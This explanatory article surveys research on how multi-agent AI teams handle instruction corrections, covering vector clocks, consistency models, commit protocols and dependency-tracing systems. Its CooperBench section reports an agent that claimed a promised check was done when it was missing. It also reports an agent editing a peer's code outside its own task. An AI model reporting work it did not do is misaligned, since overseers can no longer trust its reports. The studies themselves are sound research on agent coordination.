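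However, an agent scored zero whether it ended its run before the late result arrived or received the result and handled it badly. The first failure also matters for A and B, because an agent that has already finished can't respond to a correction unless somebody restarts it.

Zeng and colleagues also compared this arrangement with batched delivery, in which the main agent receives all the results once every subagent has finished. The nine models completed 26.0 per cent of the tasks when results arrived during the work and 29.7 per cent with batched delivery. Every model did worse when results arrived during the work, by 1.0 to 6.0 points. In one failed run, the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent still held a set of plans that the task required.

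As a remedy, Zeng and colleagues told three models to rebuild their whole remaining plan after every result while keeping the work they had already completed. Scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the number of model calls rose by 7.5 to 10.2 per cent. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether the models rebuilt their plans, so the instruction may have helped so little because the models ignored it or because their new plans were little better.

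Some developers now train agents to handle such changes. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a model for long research tasks, describes training runs in which a human corrects facts, changes priorities or cancels work while the agent is working. If the goal stays the same, the model learns to mark any later work the change affects as invalid and to notify its active subagents. If the human changes the goal, the system starts a new task and carries over whatever is still valid. These subagents work for the agent that receives the correction, whereas B is A's peer and may have made commitments of its own to C.

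## How do agents agree on which instruction is current?

B can learn that "amount" has changed from dollars to cents only from a message, and messages take time. Suppose B asks A whether to round the dollar amounts. Before reading the question, A receives the correction and sends out a notice that "amount" now holds cents. A then answers, correctly, that B needn't round anything because the amounts are always whole numbers. If B reads this answer before the notice, it will conclude that every price is in whole dollars.

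A second human, who hasn't heard about the whole-cents correction, might then tell B to allow for tenths of a cent because the firm is about to sell fuel at $3.499 a gallon. Both corrections are sensible, but a whole number can't represent 349.9 cents. A and B would each have an instruction that looks like the newest one.

### What "before" means when messages take time

As Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, pointed out, it is sometimes impossible to say which of two events on separate computers came first. Lamport replaced clock time with a relation called *happened before*, which has three rules:

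1. If one process (here, one agent) does x and later y, then x happened before y.
2. Sending a message happened before receiving it.
3. If x happened before y and y happened before z, then x happened before z.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. They needn't be simultaneous. The second human may have typed ten minutes after the first, but the corrections are still concurrent if no message about the cents had reached B by then.

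A *logical clock* is a counter that numbers events consistently with this order. Each agent raises its counter between events and attaches the current number to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it moves its counter past the attached number. If x happened before y, x always has the lower number. The reverse doesn't hold, because x can also have the lower number when the two events are concurrent. *AEP* (2026), a protocol for communication between AI agents, uses a logical clock so that whatever an agent records after reading a message gets a higher number than the message.

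Each agent needs a *vector clock*, with one counter for every agent, to detect concurrency. Agent A's counter for agent B shows how many of B's events could have influenced A. When a message arrives with the sender's clock, the receiver keeps the larger of the two clocks' numbers for each agent, then adds one to its own counter. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses vector clocks to monitor teams of language-model agents.

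In the trace below, version 1 of the contract is dollars. Each correction creates a version 2.

| Event | Single counter | Vector (A, B) | Version the agent works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A receives the correction to cents | 1 | (1, 0) | 2A: cents |
| B asks A about rounding dollars | 1 | (0, 1) | 1: dollars |
| A sends the notice about cents | 2 | (2, 0) | 2A: cents |
| B receives the correction about fuel | 2 | (0, 2) | 2B: tenths of a cent |
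| A receives B's question | 3 | (3, 1) | 2A: cents |
| B receives A's notice | 3 | (2, 3) | 2A and 2B conflict |

One event happened before another if no number in its vector is larger than the matching number in the other's and at least one is smaller. B's question has a 0 in A's place, so B wrote it before hearing of any change. The question is stale, and A should explain the cents instruction again instead of just answering. A's notice isn't stale, because nobody has replaced the cents instruction, but its vector shows that A sent it without knowing about the fuel.

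The corrections have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2). Each vector has one number larger than the other's, so the corrections are concurrent. The single counters, 1 and 2, make the fuel correction look newer, but B's counter was higher only because B had already asked a question. A rule that picks the highest number would therefore choose the fuel instruction for a reason unrelated to either human.

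In a simpler arrangement, one coordinator numbers every change to the contract. *Token Coherence* (2026), which adapts a method for keeping processor memories consistent, finds such version numbers sufficient for a single shared document, but notes that dependencies across several documents may need vector clocks. The coordinator could accept the cents change as version 2, then reject the fuel change because it was based on version 1. B would learn of the conflict at once, but network speed alone might determine which correction came first.

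### A clock can't choose between two humans

Lamport needed a complete order for computers that take turns using one resource, so he broke ties by ranking the computers arbitrarily, which works when any order will do. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) uses a similar rule when two coding agents claim the same task at once, assigning it by logical clock and then by agent identifier. If corrections were ordered this way, one human could overrule another because of an agent's identifier. The harness can use a vector clock to detect the conflict, but somebody still has to decide whose instruction has authority.

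The clock can also miss the order of two events even when the humans know it. Lamport describes a person who makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who makes a second request there. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. Likewise, the first human might tell the second about the cents over lunch, and the second might then deliberately overrule the first, but the vectors would still show two concurrent corrections.

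One of Lamport's two remedies is closely synchronised physical clocks, which would show that the second human typed later, but not whether that person knew about the cents. The other is for people to attach the first request's timestamp to the second request themselves. In the example, the second human would tell B that the fuel instruction replaces version 2A.

### What B may read after the correction

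A could write the unit into a shared record instead of relying on messages. Systems often keep several copies of such a record for speed and safety, and a change takes time to reach them all. A *consistency model* specifies what a reader may see in the meantime. *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (Viotti and Vukolić, 2015) surveys more than fifty models, of which three matter most here.

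| Consistency | What B may read once A has written "cents" | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Only "cents", in any read that starts after A's write has finished | A or B, while the copies coordinate; if the network splits, some requests may get no answer |
| Causal | "Dollars" or "cents", but only "cents" once B has seen anything that followed from the change | Nobody waits for all the copies to agree, but an update stays hidden until those it depends on have arrived |
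| Eventual | Either one, with no time limit, though all copies agree at some point if the changes stop | Nobody |

Under eventual consistency, B may see the new amount, 1999, while the unit still reads "dollars". *Consistency in Distributed Data Stores* (Roohitavaf, 2016) gives a similar example, in which a photo appears on a remote computer before the change to its album's status. Causal consistency prevents this if A writes the unit before the amount. If A writes the amount first, B can read 1999 as dollars between the two writes, even under strong consistency. Causal consistency still lets agents see concurrent changes in different orders, so C might see the cents correction last while D sees the fuel correction last.

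All three models describe what happens when B reads the record. An agent usually reads the record once, then works for some time from the copy in its context window. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, calls the resulting error *stale generation*. In Khan's example, one agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins drafting a flight booking. While it writes, the user tells another agent to change the date to 21 June. The first agent still books the 14th, although the record was correct throughout.

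The harness can prevent this by locking the record while an agent works from it, or by checking whether anything the agent read has changed just before it commits its result. In Khan's tests, checking used about 8 per cent more tokens on one type of task. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without protection, the error occurred in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of sessions on three types of task. Khan designed the first type to produce few errors and the last to produce many, so these figures don't show how common the error is in practice.

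A check at the end works only for reads that the harness can detect. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on controlling simultaneous work by agents, cites a system for tracking what agents read that missed 74 per cent of reads in one set of programming tasks. B's belief about dollars came from a message, so checking the files B had opened wouldn't have found it. Proof that B received the cents notice also wouldn't show that B relied on it. In the deletion experiment by Yu and colleagues, removing the records of which information each action relied on made 65 of 79 pairs of runs indistinguishable.

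### Identical text, incompatible plans

Some shared workspaces merge simultaneous edits automatically using *conflict-free replicated data types*, which guarantee that copies with the same edits are identical, whatever order the edits arrived in. In Pugachev's 600 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the copies always converged. But a preliminary inspection of 60 runs found conflicts of meaning in roughly 5 to 10 per cent, such as two definitions of the same thing or mismatched types of data.

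The merge works on characters, so it can't detect such conflicts. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) notes that if two agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same point, both remain in the merged file and the program no longer compiles. In the invoice example, the program compiles, but every copy can contain the same mismatch between A's cents and B's dollars.

Agents can also share every fact and still plan differently. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore proposes separating a permanent log of evidence from each agent's beliefs. The log might contain the notice about cents while B still believes the amounts are in dollars, so the beliefs need to be compared too.

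Cho and Lee tested how much explicit coordination adds to automatic merging. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents built a financial ledger, and the same model scored the code from 0 to 1. Agents that worked separately and combined their files afterwards averaged 0.456, below the 0.544 of a single agent, because one agent's main file silently overwrote the other's. A shared workspace with automatic merging raised the average to 0.575, and instructions to collaborate raised it to 0.588. Agents that also had tools for claiming files and sending messages averaged 0.669. This last increase is based on few runs and could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the separate agents and the fully coordinated ones.

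Claiming files wouldn't prevent the wrong bill, because A and B never edit the same file. They need to agree on the unit, and an agent or program that can see both tasks could arrange that.

### Does a central coordinator help?

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared teams with and without central task assignment. They gave one to five agents twenty small programming tasks that together made up a maths library, an analysis of sales data or a drawing program, and they varied how many of the tasks depended on one another. All the agents in a team used the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

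In the first experiment, a program assigned every task before work began. In the second, the agents chose tasks themselves and coordinated by message. The self-organised teams had a median of 19 test failures, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned tasks. They worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, while the teams with assigned tasks reached 1.36 times.

Agents in the self-organised teams came into conflict in three ways. They edited the same file at the same time, replaced a file a teammate had written earlier, or tried to do a task before the one it depended on was ready. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting task in the same round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three, which is nearly the same disagreement as the one over fuel prices.

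Central assignment also had a drawback, because other agents could not take over a slow agent's work. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds under central assignment, compared with 1.42 seconds in self-organised teams.

The experiment supports deciding who does what before work starts, but it is weaker evidence about corrections, because no instruction changed during a run and all dependencies were specified in advance. The assigning program also gave each chain of dependent tasks to a single agent, which removed most of the promises between agents that a correction could break. Some of the benefit may come from this grouping rather than from having a coordinator.

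### Switching to cents together

A coordinator could also make sure that A and its dependents all change version or all keep the old one. Databases do this with *two-phase commit*, which Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe in detail. Applied to A, B and C, it would work as follows:

1. A prepares the version with cents, without publishing it, and tells the coordinator that it is ready.
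2. The coordinator asks B and C to prepare.
3. B writes and tests code that reads cents, C checks that it can use the new totals, and both report that they are ready.
4. Once all three are ready, the coordinator records the decision to switch and tells everybody to go ahead.

If an agent can't prepare, or takes too long, the coordinator cancels the change and the agents keep using dollars. D's work doesn't involve invoices, so it keeps working. A successful switch among three participants takes eight messages.

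Until B reports that it is ready, it can back out on its own. After that it must wait for the coordinator's decision, so the protocol can block. If the coordinator crashes after all three agents have reported, B can't tell whether the coordinator had already told A to go ahead. A wrong guess either way produces a wrong bill, so B can only wait until somebody repairs the coordinator. If the fuel correction arrives in the meantime, B can't act on it without breaking its commitment to the coordinator.

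Gray and Lamport's remedy, *Paxos Commit*, uses several coordinators and makes progress as long as a majority of them work. Three coordinators can tolerate one failure and five can tolerate two, but using more coordinators requires more messages.

Neither protocol makes the agents act at the same instant. A may receive the decision a few seconds before B and publish 1999 while B is still using its old code. Each amount would therefore need a version label, so that B can hold any it can't read yet. Gray and Lamport assume that a failing process stops, without making mistakes or losing its state. A language-model agent can report that it is ready when its code still expects dollars, and the coordinator couldn't detect this without running a test.

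The human's correction also has to wait for the slowest dependent agent, and any dependent agent can cancel it by failing to prepare. A team might accept that delay for a change of currency unit, but would be unlikely to accept it for an instruction to stop sending emails.

### Stopping the old run

Even after everyone has agreed on the new version, A's old run may still be producing output. The server that runs the model can have words waiting for delivery and calculations under way on its processors. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, present RETIRE, a system developed at NVIDIA that deals with this leftover work. Every piece of work has a version number and belongs to a *scope*, the set of requests that the harness wants to replace together. RETIRE replaces them in five stages:

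1. *Advance* raises the scope's version number. From then on, the server rejects any output with the old number, even if it was already waiting for delivery.
2. *Fence* stops the server from starting more old work and limits what is still running. It also makes sure that nothing from the old run can still write to memory that the new run will use.
3. *Align* looks for work worth keeping. A model has to process its whole prompt before it can write, and the server stores the results. If the old and new prompts begin with the same text, RETIRE certifies the stored results for that part.
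4. *Resume* starts the new run from the certified part, so the model has to process only the rest.
5. *Reclaim* frees the old run's memory later, while the new run is already working.

The rule behind this order is "revoke first, preserve second". Across 18 trials, ordinary cancellation let through 170 tokens from old runs, while RETIRE let through none. In one test, a correction arrived 1.1 seconds into processing a long prompt and left 90 per cent of the prompt unchanged. The new run produced its first token after 951 milliseconds instead of 1,127, and the median reduction across paired runs was 17.1 per cent. When no correction came, the extra checks slowed text generation by about 1 per cent.

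The advantage was larger when corrections came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues took the busiest two minutes from a month of recorded coding-agent interruptions and replayed them three times. With ordinary cancellation, the server delivered 40,499 outdated tokens, and only three of the nine final versions produced any output. With RETIRE, it delivered no outdated tokens, and all nine final versions made progress. The timing came from real sessions, but the prompts were artificial. Many of the other tests had only three to five runs.

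RETIRE's certificate covers stored calculations, not the truth of the text they were computed from. If the old and new prompts both begin with A's promise of dollars, the results for that passage are valid to reuse, and the new run still has the promise in its context.

The harness also has to set the scope and handle actions outside the model, such as C's emails. If the scope covers only A's requests, the server blocks A's old output while B keeps publishing totals based on dollars. The harness can include B only if it has a record that B's totals depend on what A promised.

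## Which of the peers' work does the correction invalidate?

With a record of who relies on what, the harness can trace a correction from one piece of work to the next instead of stopping the whole team. In the invoice team the chain is short:

A's promise of dollars → B's code for adding amounts → the invoice totals → C's emails

B's tests, with their sample value of 19.99, also depend on the promise. To trace the correction, the harness starts at the promise it breaks and follows the arrows. It marks B's code and tests, then any total B computes from the new data, then the emails C hasn't sent yet. No arrow leads to D, so D keeps working.

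A mark means only that the work is suspect. If B divides the new amounts by 100 and keeps delivering totals in dollars, C has nothing to rewrite and only has to hold its emails until B's totals are right again.

The result also depends on how finely the harness records what each agent uses. If A keeps the customers' email addresses in the same file as the amounts, and D's login page reads the addresses, a harness that traces changes by file would stop D. In *EA-Graph*, Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) measured this effect in artificial software projects with 96 behaviours each. After a change to the values and rules these behaviours relied on, about 17 of the 96 were affected, but tracing by file marked about 88 as affected. Their system can instead trace a single entry in a table.

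EA-Graph also covers cases where nobody can tell yet whether the work is still valid. If the human says the payment company will supply the amounts, but nobody has seen the company's data, B can't tell whether its code will still work. EA-Graph would label B's earlier test result "unprovable" and keep the last version that passed, so B neither guesses nor deletes working code.

### Work that has another reason to stand

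Even a precise trace marks some work that is still correct. Suppose one of B's tests expects a total of $19.99, which B took from A's sample data, and the customer's signed order gives the same price. The sample input has to change to 1999, but the expected total is still right, and B needs it because this test would catch a bill for $1,999.00.

*Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that handles this case by recording the justifications for each of its beliefs. When an assumption is withdrawn, the program can update the beliefs that relied on it without working everything out again. It keeps any belief that still has at least one valid justification.

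The justifications also have to be well founded, so two beliefs can't survive by supporting only each other. B might believe the amounts are in dollars because C's emails print a dollar sign, while C prints the dollar sign because B reports dollars. After A's switch, each belief still has a recorded justification, but that justification depends only on the other belief.

Database researchers had the same problem with tables that a program computes from other tables. In *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993) offered two solutions. One is to count the ways of deriving each result, subtract one whenever a derivation fails, and delete the result when the count reaches zero. The expected total of $19.99 starts with a count of two and drops to one, so it stays. But counting works only if no result helps derive itself. In the dollar-sign circle, each belief would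 keep the other's count above zero forever.

The other solution, *Delete and Rederive*, can handle circles. Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017), in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, set it out in three phases:

1. Delete everything that depends, directly or indirectly, on the withdrawn fact, even if some of it may still be true.
2. Look for another derivation of each deleted result from what is left, and restore the results that have one.
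3. Add the new facts and work out everything that follows from them and from the restored results.

For the invoice team, the first phase removes B's code, the expected total, the invoice totals and the unsent emails from use. The second restores the expected total, because the signed order supports it. In the third, B writes code for cents and computes new totals, and C can send its emails. The first phase also removes the dollar-sign circle, and no later phase restores it.

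This order is usefully cautious, since C can't send an email based on a result that is still in doubt. The drawback is that the second phase can be slow. Hu and colleagues give an example in which computing all the results from scratch takes a number of steps proportional to the number of facts, *n*, while looking for other derivations after a deletion takes about *n*² steps. The Backward/Forward algorithm looks for other support before it deletes anything, and is often faster, though not always. If every such search required a call to a language model, B might do better to rewrite a short piece of code than to prove that the code can stay as it is.

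He and Yu apply the same idea to agents' beliefs. In their example, an agent wrongly concludes that a database has crashed and shuts it down. If somebody restores the database but leaves the belief in the agent's memory, the agent shuts the database down again. Their procedure deactivates the false belief and everything derived from it, then tries to rederive any belief that still has at least one valid premise. Their pseudocode lacks the third phase of Delete and Rederive, so it doesn't return to a belief whose only premise it has just restored, and some sound conclusions stay inactive. He and Yu have tried the procedure only in a preliminary simulation.

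### Dependencies that nobody recorded

All these methods require the dependencies to be known in advance. If nothing links B's code to A's message about dollars, the trace misses B and therefore C.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured the harm such gaps cause, using a single agent with a long-term memory. In one simulated history, a software library uses a model that somebody signed with a security key. The agent checks all three and records in its memory that they passed. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked but doesn't mention the library. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library.

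When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 62 per cent of the items invalidated by a failure in something they depended on. The rate was 55 per cent when the failure was one step away and 71 per cent when it was three or more steps away. The agent decided on 657 invalid items from memory alone, with nothing about the failure in its context window, and published 645 of them.

If the text in the agent's context window is the same whether or not the key is still valid, the agent can't tell which is the case, however well it reasons. It has to check again or get help from something outside that window. B has the same problem when the human corrects A.

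Wang and colleagues propose a memory called Tether, which stores the exact versions each check relied on. It stores them when the agent records the check, because they are usually still in view then. Before the agent later reads a stored "passed", software follows these links through the whole memory and changes the result to "unsettled" if anything it relied on has failed or has a newer version.

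With Tether, the agent published only 0.3 per cent of the affected items and made 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding all stored results after any failure was just as safe but took 32 per cent more checks than Tether did. That increase roughly indicates how much extra work stopping every agent would cause, although it counts one agent's checks rather than the work four agents would lose.

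These results came from histories in which the user stated the dependencies in the same session as the check. When the two came in separate sessions, the agent published between 9.4 and 22.1 per cent of the affected items. The invoice team could have the same problem, because A's message about dollars may reach B long before B writes the code that relies on it. B should therefore note "assumes dollars, from A's first message" beside the code when writing it. If B waits for a correction, the message may no longer be in its context window.

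### How REVISE sorts the work

Tether withdraws stored conclusions, but a correction may also arrive while some agents are partway through a step and others are about to start one. REVISE, a system by Qi and colleagues, handles finished, running and future steps together. It works on structured workflows, in which a program divides the job into steps and tracks which steps receive each step's result.

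REVISE numbers the versions of each instruction, plan or intermediate result (an *artifact*). Whenever a step reads part of an artifact, REVISE records which part and how the step used it. A *data read* supplies a value, as when B's code adds up the amounts. A *control read* determines what happens next. Suppose bills over $1,000 go to a manager for approval and the rest go straight to the customer. The step that routes each bill makes a control read of its total, so after A's switch it could send a $19.99 bill to the manager.

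When the correction arrives, REVISE compares the old and new artifacts and lists the paths that have changed, such as an invoice's "amount" field. It then finds the affected set, which is every step that read one of these paths and every step that used those steps' results. A step that read only the customer's name isn't in it. REVISE then assigns each step one of five actions.

| Action | When it applies | In the invoice example |
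|---|---|---|
| Cancel | The step is affected and running | B's test run with dollar samples |
| Avoid | The step is affected and hasn't started | C's next batch of emails |
| Recompute | The step is affected and finished, or REVISE cancelled or avoided it, and the job still needs it | B's code for adding amounts |
| Continue | The step is unaffected and running | D's work on the login page |
| Reuse | The step is unaffected and finished | A's list of customer addresses |

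The last two decisions are provisional, because a running step may not have read all its data yet. D could look unaffected when the correction arrives, then read the invoice amounts to show customers their balance after they log in. Each step works from a fixed snapshot of the data, so D would get the old dollar values. Just before D publishes its page, REVISE compares everything D has read with every revision since D started, and finds the conflict. It also checks that the results D built on are still current.

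REVISE performs this check and publication under a single lock, so a correction can't take effect between them. External effects, such as C's emails, wait until the check succeeds.

Qi and colleagues compared REVISE's results with those of a complete run on the latest instructions. All 15,939 executions matched, and none produced a stale output or effect. Of these, 15,000 came from a test of performance under heavy load. Stronger evidence comes from the 300 executions designed to cause trouble, with late reads, several corrections in a row and missing records of what a step had read.

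In an application built with LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, REVISE also made 56.0 per cent fewer model calls than a full restart and 43.6 per cent fewer than a method that redid everything after the first conflict. With another framework, LLMCompiler, the reductions were 40.6 and 31.3 per cent. The method that redid everything after the first conflict had the same dependency records as REVISE, so REVISE's advantage over it came from keeping later work that the correction hadn't affected.

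Making fewer calls saved little text or time. With LLMCompiler, REVISE used only 7.9 per cent fewer tokens than a full restart. On LangGraph, the median job finished only 5.9 per cent sooner than with the method that redid everything after the first conflict. Likewise, with the invoices, sparing D a restart would save work but wouldn't help B and C get the bill right any sooner.

When REVISE lacks detailed records, it redoes more work. If it can find the earliest point of conflict, it keeps the work before that point and redoes the rest. If it can't find a safe starting point, it restarts the whole job. In all 48 test cases without detailed records, recovery was equivalent to a full restart.

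This fallback would matter a lot in a free-form team. REVISE's tests cover structured workflows within one process, where software can observe each read of a named field. They don't cover four agents that message one another, run on separate machines or crash. If the harness couldn't establish what D had read, even D would have to start again under REVISE's rule.

### Strict and weak dependencies

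For free-form work, something has to find the dependencies in what people and agents have written. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, a memory system for a single agent that attempts this. (Six researchers worked on both StateGraph and Tether, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.) StateGraph looks for pairs of stored statements that may be connected, then asks a language model whether the second would still hold if the first no longer did and everything else stayed the same.

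Work has a *strict* dependency on a promise or instruction if it would fail without it. The dependency is *weak* if the promise or instruction only contributes to the work, which would become uncertain or could be supported by other evidence without it. Sharing a topic does not create a dependency. B's code depends strictly on the promise of dollars. C's plan to send the first bills on Friday may depend weakly on A's original instruction, because A expected to finish by Thursday and the change to cents could delay A's work.

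When a statement fails, StateGraph withdraws any others that strictly depend on it, unless they have independent support, and repeats the process for each statement it withdraws. If a statement depends on the failed one only weakly and has no other support, StateGraph marks it as uncertain and doesn't check the statements that depend on it. So C's Friday plan would need to be reviewed, but the correction wouldn't cancel it.

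One of the test cases is very similar to the invoice team's situation. A parcel's address determines a courier label, the label determines a delivery estimate of Thursday, and an email with that estimate is waiting to be sent. The parcel also contains a gift note. When the user corrected the address, StateGraph withdrew the label, the estimate and the email, and left the gift note unchanged.

Across 50 such cases, Wang and colleagues measured errors in both directions and tried removing parts of the system. The figures are percentages.

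| Version | Valid statements wrongly withdrawn | Invalid statements left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Complete StateGraph | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| No check for independent support | 21.0 | 10.0 |
| Everything reachable withdrawn | 25.0 | 9.5 |
| No tracing beyond the direct conflict | 7.0 | 58.0 |

Withdrawing everything reachable caught very few additional invalid statements and threw out almost five times as many valid ones. But the complete system still left about one in nine invalid statements in place. For the invoice team, keeping an invalid result is worse than withdrawing a valid one, because it can lead to a customer getting a wrong bill, while rechecking a valid result takes B some time.

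Some of these misses probably come from the search for connected statements, which proposed only 62.5 per cent of the true dependencies, and the later steps can't recover the ones it missed. The same model both proposes and checks the dependencies, so it may make the same mistake twice. The right answer isn't always clear either, because the human annotators agreed only moderately about the type of dependency. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because the researchers tested only one model, on 50 cases they wrote themselves.

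Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, skipped the search for dependencies and gave their memory system the correct ones. Even then, tracing made only a modest difference to the agent's final answers. The agent got 11 of 300 questions wrong without tracing and 3 wrong with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

PACMI marks old records as replaced instead of deleting them. The invoice team would need this too. If a customer disputes a bill from before the correction, C needs a record that "amount" held dollars at the time, or it will read the old 19.99 as about twenty cents.

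## Is it enough to tell the peers?

Suppose A learns from the trace that B relies on A's promise that "amount" holds dollars, and A writes to B that it now holds cents. The notice only helps if B receives it, uses it and ends up with code that computes the right total. B may never receive the notice if it has already finished its run. It may read the notice and carry on in dollars. Or it may rewrite its code for cents but keep adding a delivery fee of 5, which used to mean five dollars and now means five cents.

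Several research groups have tested how well coding agents manage these steps. In the coding experiments below, the two agents' tasks affect each other from the start, and no human changes an instruction during the run. The results are therefore evidence about A's notice, but not about how A handles the correction that prompts it.

### Patches that pass alone and fail together

In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) measured what happens when an agent isn't told about a peer's change, and how much a perfect notice would help. Their benchmark, STALE, uses Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. One of Django's helper functions, phone2numeric, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. In one test, a script renames this function to phone_to_numeric. Meanwhile GPT-5.5, which has only the old code, writes a new function that strips spaces and hyphens from a phone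 number and then calls phone2numeric. Each set of edits (a *patch*) works alone, and Git merges the two without a conflict. The merged program crashes because it calls phone2numeric, which no longer exists.

To count such failures, Xia and colleagues run one combined set of tests on the first patch alone, on the second patch alone and on the merged code. They measure interference as the number of tests that fail on the merged code but pass with each patch alone. They merge the same patches they tested alone, so variation between agent runs can't affect the result.

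They adopted this procedure after a mistake. At first they tested each patch only on its own task's tests, so if a patch broke the other task's test by itself, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like interference. When they ran the same tests every time and discarded the agents' changes to test files, almost all the interference in one part of the study disappeared.

That part used 417 pairs of real changes by Django's developers. A GPT-5-class model solved each task without seeing the other change in the pair, and only one of 834 runs showed any interference. Interference was far more common on tasks built to clash. In these, scripts changed 12 real Django helpers in three ways (a new name, an extra required input or a different type of result) while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the helper. Without a notice, the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97 per cent). With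 a message that fully described the change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded (82 per cent).

Neither failure rate shows how often a working team would have this problem. Xia and colleagues designed the 108 runs to produce a clash. The 417 pairs came from changes that reviewers had accepted, so the developers may have already removed any clashes. An estimate would need records of what parallel agents produce before review.

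The 82 per cent is also close to a best case for the notice. A template generated each message from the known change, after the change was complete. A would be describing a change it is still making, to an agent partway through its own work, and the study didn't test messages like that. Some agents also failed after reading a perfect message. When the helper had a new required input, the agent sometimes responded to the notice by editing the helper, which was its peer's part of the job, instead of changing how it called the helper. This edit conflicted with the peer's patch, which had already changed the helper.

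A switch from dollars to cents is harder to notice than a missing function, because nothing crashes. Xia and colleagues describe a similar case but don't measure how common such cases are. One agent makes a shop keep copies of recently used prices, and another adds a bulk price update that doesn't clear those copies. A price then drops from 100 to 80, but the shop still shows 100.

### Pairs that can write to each other

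*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents write their own messages, whereas STALE uses a ready-made one. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible but usually affect the same code. Each agent works on its own copy and sees only its own feature. It can send a message at any time, and the harness puts it into the other agent's prompt at that agent's next step. Afterwards a program merges the two patches and runs the tests for both features.

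Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about a quarter of the tasks. A single agent assigned both features completed nearly twice as many. In a small trial of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four.

Dividing the work doesn't fully explain this. In the conference version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents solved three under the same conditions. They also found that even when each agent in a pair could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time.

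The agents spent up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages, but when Khatua and colleagues switched messaging off, the success rate didn't change significantly for any model. Messages did significantly reduce merge conflicts for four of the five models. They probably didn't improve the success rate because agents mostly settled *where* each of them would edit, and a program can merge cleanly and still be wrong. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code should use. A and B could likewise agree on who edits which lines without discussing the unit of money.

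The researchers then read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, and the other worked as if it weren't happening. Khatua and colleagues call this a failure of *expectation*.
- In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or promised something its peer had no way to check (*commitment*). One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the check was missing from the merged code.
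- In 26 per cent, the exchange itself broke down (*communication*), for example because nobody answered a direct question.

Faster or more reliable delivery would mainly help with the last group, and perhaps not much there, since the harness already delivered every message at the next step. The percentages are rough because they come from the researchers' own reading of a small sample. Still, the largest group is a problem for A, because B can have the notice about cents in its context window and go on as if A's data were in dollars.

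### Do newer models do better?

The original tests used models from 2025, and newer ones score much higher. CooperBench (2026), the project's own results page from May, reports tests with GPT-5.5 running in Codex. Two agents that shared their work through Git passed 51 per cent of the tasks, a single agent passed 56 per cent, and a team with a lead passed 61 per cent. In the team, each agent builds one feature, and both share a task list and a scratchpad. The lead then merges the two features and tests the result.

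On a sample of about 50 tasks, the team's passes fell from 31 of 50 to 20 of 48 without the task list, and to 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. Making one agent responsible for the combined result also seems to matter. In pairs without a lead, 32 per cent of runs ended with two identical patches because the agents had copied each other's work and lost one of the features. The lead typically worked for a little over two minutes after the other agent had finished, about as long as that agent had worked in total.

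Some of the low scores came from broken tasks in the benchmark. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, excluded 183 of the 652 tasks for this reason. Of the rest, ordinary pairs passed 59.1 per cent, teams with a lead 74.4 per cent, and Relic, the paper's own system, 79.1 per cent. Relic lets agents turn repeated problems, such as an unannounced interface change, into standing rules for the team. Broken tasks can't explain why pairs do worse than single agents, because both attempted them. With Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of 47 tasks, a single agent passed 26, an ordinary pair 13 and Relic 28.

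The pattern also appears outside programming. *CoCoBench* (2026) tested agents that plan physical tasks together, using models that included GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that messages generally helped separate agents but only partly made up for the loss of a central planner that could see everyone's information.

### Messages that nobody reads in time

B may also get the notice too late. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of programming tasks. In each pair, two people who don't know each other's plans each give an agent a request that affects the same program.

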